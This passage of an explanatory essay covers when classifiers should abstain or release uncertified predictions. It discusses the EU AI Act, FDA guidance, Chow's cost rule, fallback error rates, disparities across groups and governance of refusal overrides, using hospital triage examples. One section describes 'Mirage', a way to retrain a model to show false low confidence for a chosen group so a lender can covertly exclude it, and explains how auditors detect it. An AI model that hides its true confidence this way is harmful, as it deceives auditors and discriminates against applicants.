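Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a target risk. Providers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, and they must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A provider could meet the first requirement by stating before calibration that it wants at most 5% wrong labels, with a failure probability of 10%. The Act leaves both numbers to the provider. It also doesn't specify what happens if a provider fails its own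 test and then loosens the threshold, although the provider might find it hard to argue that the new threshold was defined beforehand.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for systems on the high-risk list, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The original Act placed medical devices in this second group, which would normally include sepsis predictors and eye-screening software. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

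### FDA rules and guidance

In the United States, some of the most detailed requirements apply to one type of device at a time. The FDA order for IDx-DR created the class "retinal diagnostic software device", and later products of that type must meet the requirements for the class. The manufacturer must test the software under realistic conditions. The labelling must give the clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals, and explain how to obtain good images. It must also warn that patients need to be told to get follow-up care, because the software provides only a screening result.

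These conditions would let a careful reader of the label see the gap between 75% and 85% in the IDx-DR trial, since the interval from 81.8% to 91.2% has to appear beside the estimate. They set no general minimum for accuracy. The FDA decides case by case whether the results justify authorisation, and it discussed IDx-DR's performance goals with the company before the trial. The conditions also don't require the software to reject poor images, although a manufacturer whose system gave results for unreadable photographs would probably find it harder to meet its goals.

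The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers tell users that a device contains AI, what data it needs, how well it performed in testing and in which groups of patients, and what its known limitations are. If patients operate the device themselves, they should get information they can understand. Principles that the FDA issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024 go further and call for informing patients whose care a device affects, even when a clinician operates it.

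FDA guidance is not binding, in draft or final form, and neither of these documents calls for a guarantee at a stated target risk. A manufacturer that followed the draft guidance would report the triage classifier's 28 errors in 700 answers with a confidence interval. Staff could then work out that the data do not establish that the classifier meets the hospital's 5% limit, but only if they knew about the limit.

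## When to abstain and when to release with a warning

Whether the hospital should show labels it could not certify depends on how much harm showing them would do, how much harm withholding them would do, and who would be harmed in each case. These rules do not settle that question.

### Promises, irreversible errors and users who cannot check

If the hospital has told people that at most 5% of labels are wrong, it has a reason to withhold uncertified labels even when they would do more good than harm. Nurses may have stopped double-checking labels because of that limit, and patients may have accepted the system on that condition. The hospital can withdraw the promise and issue a notice, but the notice has to reach people before they act on a label.

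The risk of irreversible errors is another reason to abstain. Many learning algorithms start by trying every action, assuming that later gains will make up for early mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. In their model, a program repeatedly chooses between acting and abstaining. Abstaining is worth 0, while acting is worth at most 1 but can lose any amount on cases far from the familiar ones. They prove that if extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough, a program that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm abstains when a case is too unfamiliar and otherwise acts unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful.

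Bhatia and Neuman similarly argue that the confidence a software agent needs before it acts should depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. In triage, a doctor can quickly correct an "urgent" label on a sprained ankle, but if a heart attack patient is labelled "can wait", the doctor may arrive too late. The hospital could therefore show only the "urgent" labels after a refusal, but staff would soon learn that a blank file often means "can wait".

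Abstaining also makes more sense when the user can't check the output. A nurse can examine the patient before accepting a label, but someone who reads "can wait" on a symptom-checking website usually can't verify it, so they may delay care they need if the label is wrong.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow published a rule in 1970 for weighing errors against abstentions. As Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, summarise it, a classifier should abstain whenever the risk of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an error does harm H, abstaining costs C, and the answer has a probability r of being wrong, the classifier should answer when

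$$rH \le C$$

Suppose an answer has an 8% risk of being wrong and an error does 100 units of harm. The expected harm of answering is 8 units. If the staff time and delay of referring the case to a specialist amount to 6 units of harm, the system should refer it, but if they amount to 12, it should answer.

The rule can also be written as a confidence threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. With a harm of 100, a referral cost of 6 requires 94% certainty and a cost of 12 requires 88%. An answer with an 8% risk is 92% certain, so the system should refer the case at the lower cost and answer at the higher one.

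Chow's rule applies to each case separately, while the hospital's 5% target is an average. If a referral counts as 12 units of harm, Chow's rule means referring all the hard patients in the earlier three-group example, because the classifier mislabels about 44% of them. But the classifier could label about 20 of them per 1,000 patients and still meet the 5% target, because its few errors on clear patients keep the average down. Each of those 20 labels has an expected harm of 44 units, so the expected harm from labeling these patients is about 640 units higher than from referring them.

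In the same example, abstaining on the 200 hard patients prevents 88 classifier errors, but abstaining on the 200 less clear ones prevents only 20. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes this pattern in Chow's trade-off between errors and abstentions, where each additional abstention prevents fewer errors as the desired error rate falls.

Both errors and abstentions can have unequal costs. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, generalise Chow's rule so that the cost of abstaining can depend on the true outcome. In triage, waiting for a nurse does more harm to an urgent patient than to one who could have waited anyway. Here are some invented costs:

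| | Patient is urgent | Patient can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Label "urgent" | 0 | 5 |
| Label "can wait" | 100 | 0 |
| Abstain | 10 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the patient is urgent, the expected costs are 5(1 − p) for "urgent", 100p for "can wait" and 2 + 8p for abstaining. The classifier should label the patient "can wait" if p is below about 2%, abstain between 2% and 23%, and label the patient "urgent" above 23%. A patient with a 30% chance of being urgent would therefore get the label "urgent", although it would probably be wrong. A hospital that minimises harm in this way may have a higher error rate than one that minimises errors, so a target of 5% wrong labels can lead to more harm.

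### When 8% is an upper bound

Chow's rule needs the actual probability of an error, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows this exactly in practice. After calibration, the hospital has an observed error rate and an upper bound, and the two can support different decisions.

One error in 47 answers is an observed rate of 2.1%, with an upper bound of 8.0% at δ = 10%. If the harm of referral is 12, answering has the lower expected harm at either rate. If the harm of referral is 6, answering has the lower expected harm at the observed rate, but referral does at the upper bound. Someone who had considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test would now expect a rate of 4.1%, at which answering also has the lower expected harm.

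Using the upper bound on risk in Chow's rule protects against the possibility that the true risk is high. If the true risk is 8%, answering causes 2 more units of expected harm per case than referral, but if it is 2.1%, referral causes 3.9 more units than answering. A hospital that always refers in this situation therefore risks causing more harm than it is trying to avoid. Always referring can still be right if the hospital has promised a limit on risk, or if a bad outcome could be much worse than 100 units. But an operator who uses an upper bound in Chow's rule should not claim that the result minimizes expected harm.

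### When the fallback makes mistakes

The example also assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist is wrong on 5% of the referred cases, the expected loss from referral is 11, with 6 from time and delay and 5 from errors. Answering is then better, because its expected loss is 8. If the loss from time and delay stays at 6, answering is better whenever the specialist's error rate exceeds 2%.

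Sawarni and colleagues study rules for deciding whether to treat a patient, and they model abstention as an imperfect fallback. In their model, abstaining has the value of choosing at random between treating and not treating, plus a small bonus.

To judge the whole service, the hospital has to add the errors on answered and unanswered cases. If p is now the answer rate,

$$R_{\text{total}} = p\,R_{\text{answered}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{fallback}}$$

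where R_fallback is the fallback's risk on the cases that reach it. These are often harder than average, so a nurse's usual error rate may be too optimistic.

At the 0.90 threshold, the triage classifier labelled 700 of 1,000 patients and got 28 wrong. Suppose that nurses working alone would mislabel 5% of those 700 and 20% of the other 300, and that staff accept every label they see.

| Arrangement | Classifier's errors | Nurses' errors | Total risk |
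|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels 700, nurses assess 300 | 28 | 60 | 8.8% |
| Nurses assess everyone | 0 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Classifier labels everyone | 120 | 0 | 12.0% |

The total risk is above 5% in every row, including the first, where the labels have a 4% error rate. The upper bound on that rate was 5.1%, so the hospital could not have certified the labels. Yet withholding them would raise the expected number of errors from 88 to 95. If the true error rate were 5.1%, showing them would lead to about 96 errors, slightly more than withholding them. The hospital therefore can't choose between the first two rows without knowing how well its nurses do alone.

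The comparison also leaves out the nurses' workload. With 1,000 patients to assess instead of 300, they have less time for each, and their error rate may rise.

### If nobody can take over

When no person is available, abstaining often can't be justified as the safe choice. Liaw and Plaut designed their model for programs without a human to ask, but they always give abstaining a value of zero. That value is too high when a patient is bleeding, because the bleeding continues if the software displays nothing.

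Bhatia and Neuman describe a less dramatic case. A software agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's software then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the transaction, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the system to explain which steps are complete, and which of them it can and can't undo. The user would then choose which loss to accept.

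The operator can answer this objection by calculating with the real cost of abstaining instead of zero. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining can differ from case to case. A hospital could assign a higher cost at night, when no specialist is on site, and so abstain less often. It should set these costs in advance, because staff under pressure could otherwise justify releasing almost any prediction by raising the cost of abstaining.

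### Uneven abstention across groups

Abstention can also help some groups more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model was right 65% of the time on the worst group and 77% on the next worst when it answered everything. When it answered only the half of the examples it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because it was most confident in its wrong answers for that group.

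Another dataset contains chest X-rays, which the model checks for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, and a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients who have not yet been treated.

The answer rate can also differ between groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image classifiers on photographs of land and water birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds. When the threshold was set so that the classifiers answered 80% of images, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. A different confidence score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6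 points. A score that spreads abstentions more evenly in one hospital could therefore increase errors for some patients in another.

Abstention rates can be similar across groups, and uneven rates are not always unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions abstained on 19% to 22% of cases regardless of gender. They abstained more often for older year groups (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%), probably because older students get harder questions.

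Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group if the model was about equally accurate across groups before it abstained. Training such a model requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. Casacuberta and Kanade instead try to keep each group's abstention rate nearly as low as the best comparable classifier could achieve for that group, but their experiments used synthetic data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. Small groups therefore don't lose predictions just because they are small, but their predictions may rest on little evidence.

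Showing every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones would avoid sending some people through a different process. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare flagging with abstaining for loans and for predictions of reoffending. They conclude that flags are easier to defend under UK discrimination law but may not improve decisions. If an uncertain prediction favours an applicant, a prejudiced lender might overrule it and refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most overrides do no better than chance or favour people who are already advantaged.

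Their objection to a two-track process applies to abstention on individual cases. A hospital that withholds every label after a refusal treats all patients the same way, although its nurses may still be less accurate for some groups. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the final decisions for each group with and without the labels.

### Uncertainty as an excuse

An institution can pretend that its model is uncertain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long review, hoping they will give up. A regulator who looks only at rejections and accuracy sees nothing wrong.

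A lender could do this with a method called Mirage, which retrains a model to be less confident about a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. In a test on a dataset of loans, the chosen group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 60%, while its accuracy stayed at about 94% for the group and about 92% for all applicants.

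An auditor can detect this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model is right much more often than its confidence implies, someone may have lowered the confidence deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the audit's result without revealing the model. The audit only works if the test data include enough people from the affected group. A poor result justifies an investigation but doesn't prove discrimination, because it can also have an innocent cause.

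An institution could misuse a rule that withholds the whole system when its risk guarantee cannot be met. With 200 calibration cases, even a model that made no errors could not be certified to meet a 0.1% risk target, so an agency that wanted to withdraw a service could choose that target and claim that the statistics required the withdrawal. An auditor should therefore check whether a perfect model could have passed with the same number of calibration cases.

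### Warnings and responsibility

A warning can also be a way to pass on blame. Sargeant and colleagues discuss *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score from a commercial tool called COMPAS. The court required five written warnings with each report, including one that the company does not disclose how it calculates the score because the method is a trade secret. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges can do little to evaluate the tool and the score may still anchor their decision.

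Anyone who receives such a warning needs enough time and information to act on it, and the authority to disregard the output. Two minutes per patient gives a nurse little time to act on a warning, and the nurse has little authority if a manager questions every decision that differs from the label. If the nurse then follows a wrong label, the hospital can't reasonably use the notice that the nurse's assessment takes precedence to blame the nurse. The hospital remains responsible for choosing to show the label.

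The patient usually bears the harm but may never see the warning. Informing patients helps, but consent also requires an alternative. A patient who can ask for a nurse's assessment without waiting much longer can meaningfully agree to an uncertified label. An unconscious patient can't consent at all, and a person who needs a benefit payment to buy food may feel unable to refuse.

### If the target was arbitrary

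The hospital may have chosen 5% because it is a round number. If so, it can learn little from a bound of 5.1% about whether the labels are worth showing, and nurses who are wrong 5% of the time might reasonably ask why the limit matters.

It is better to derive the target from the harm of an error, the cost of referral and the accuracy of the fallback. If nurses alone are wrong on 5% of the patients the classifier would label, and their time costs nothing extra, the labels stop helping when their error rate reaches 5%. If assessing 100 patients costs as much as one error, the limit rises to 6%.

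If the hospital chose its 5% target arbitrarily, it has good reason to choose a better one for the next calibration. That doesn't justify using the new target to declare success on the old data, because the hospital would probably not have reconsidered the target if the system had passed. In the meantime, it can report the bound it has and explain why it now thinks 5% was the wrong limit.

### Three cases

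The best response to a refusal can differ even when the system's error rate is the same. In the invented cases below, 8% of labels are wrong, each error does 100 units of harm, and people follow the labels they see. The table gives the expected harm per case.

| Case | Withhold the label | Refer to a person | Show the label with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency on a ship with no doctor | 20, because the ship's medic alone is wrong 20% of the time | Not possible | 8 |
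| Routine eye screening | 20, because patients go home and 20% have the disease | 7, from a cost of 6 and a 1% error rate | 8 |
| Benefits decision | 70, because nobody is paid and 70% are eligible | 9, from a cost of 6 and a 3% error rate | 8 |

The medic on the ship should see the label with the upper bound on its error rate and the number of test cases. If the 8% came from one error in 12 cases, the upper bound at δ = 10% would be 29%. The label would still probably help, but the operator couldn't show that it was better than the medic's own judgement. A safe default may be better than either. If a helicopter could evacuate every such patient at a cost of 5 units each, the medic wouldn't need the label.

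In routine screening, referral is the better choice because a short wait for a specialist does little harm, while a patient with a wrong negative result may go untreated until the next screening. However, if the whole programme has failed certification, it would have to refer everyone at once. The queue could raise the loss assigned to referral from 6 to 12, and releasing the labels would then have the lower expected loss. The clinic could instead use the uncertified scores only to decide who sees the specialist first, so that a mistake would usually delay a diagnosis rather than prevent it.

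In the benefits case, the sum slightly favours showing the label, but it doesn't account for who bears the errors. A wrong refusal can cost a family its rent, while the cost of a wrong payment is spread across all taxpayers. A claimant also needs reasons for a refusal in order to appeal it, and a confidence score doesn't provide any. The agency should therefore have caseworkers decide any claim it might refuse, without showing them the label, and set a deadline so that a long delay doesn't amount to a refusal. Where the label is "eligible", the agency could start provisional payments immediately. Caseworkers would then guess that the remaining claims had been labelled "not eligible", so the agency should also send them some claims labelled "eligible".

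Sargeant and colleagues might prefer to show caseworkers all the labels with a flag, since withholding them discards information. That would be reasonable if the agency had evidence that its caseworkers use flagged labels well. Without that evidence, a small reduction in expected cost is a weak reason to let an uncertified label influence whether someone can pay their rent.

### Who sets the target and who can override a refusal

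The developer shouldn't set the target alone, because the developer benefits when the system answers more cases. It also can't know how long patients wait for a nurse or how often that nurse is wrong. In a hospital, a committee of emergency physicians, triage nurses and patient representatives could estimate the harms and choose the target, with a statistician to explain how many calibration cases the target would require. For a benefits system, a public authority accountable to voters or courts should set the target. Whoever sets it should record the target and their reasons before anyone sees the calibration results.

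Overriding a refusal should require approval from someone who is responsible for patient safety and does not work for the team that built or bought the system. A programmer should not be able to override a refusal by writing code that ignores an error message.

The approval should state the upper bound, the estimated risk of the fallback and why showing the labels is likely to do less harm than withholding them. It should also have an end date. A hospital might show the labels for three months while it collects more calibration data, and withdraw them if the next planned test fails. If waiting does little harm, the hospital can collect the same data by running the classifier without showing its labels and comparing them with the physicians' findings.

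A medic alone with a patient may have to decide before a committee can meet, so they should be able to request a withheld label, see its bound and record why they used it. Their request should not release the labels to everyone else. Stopping the system should be much easier than starting it, so any nurse who sees a dangerous pattern of errors should be able to suspend the labels until someone has investigated.
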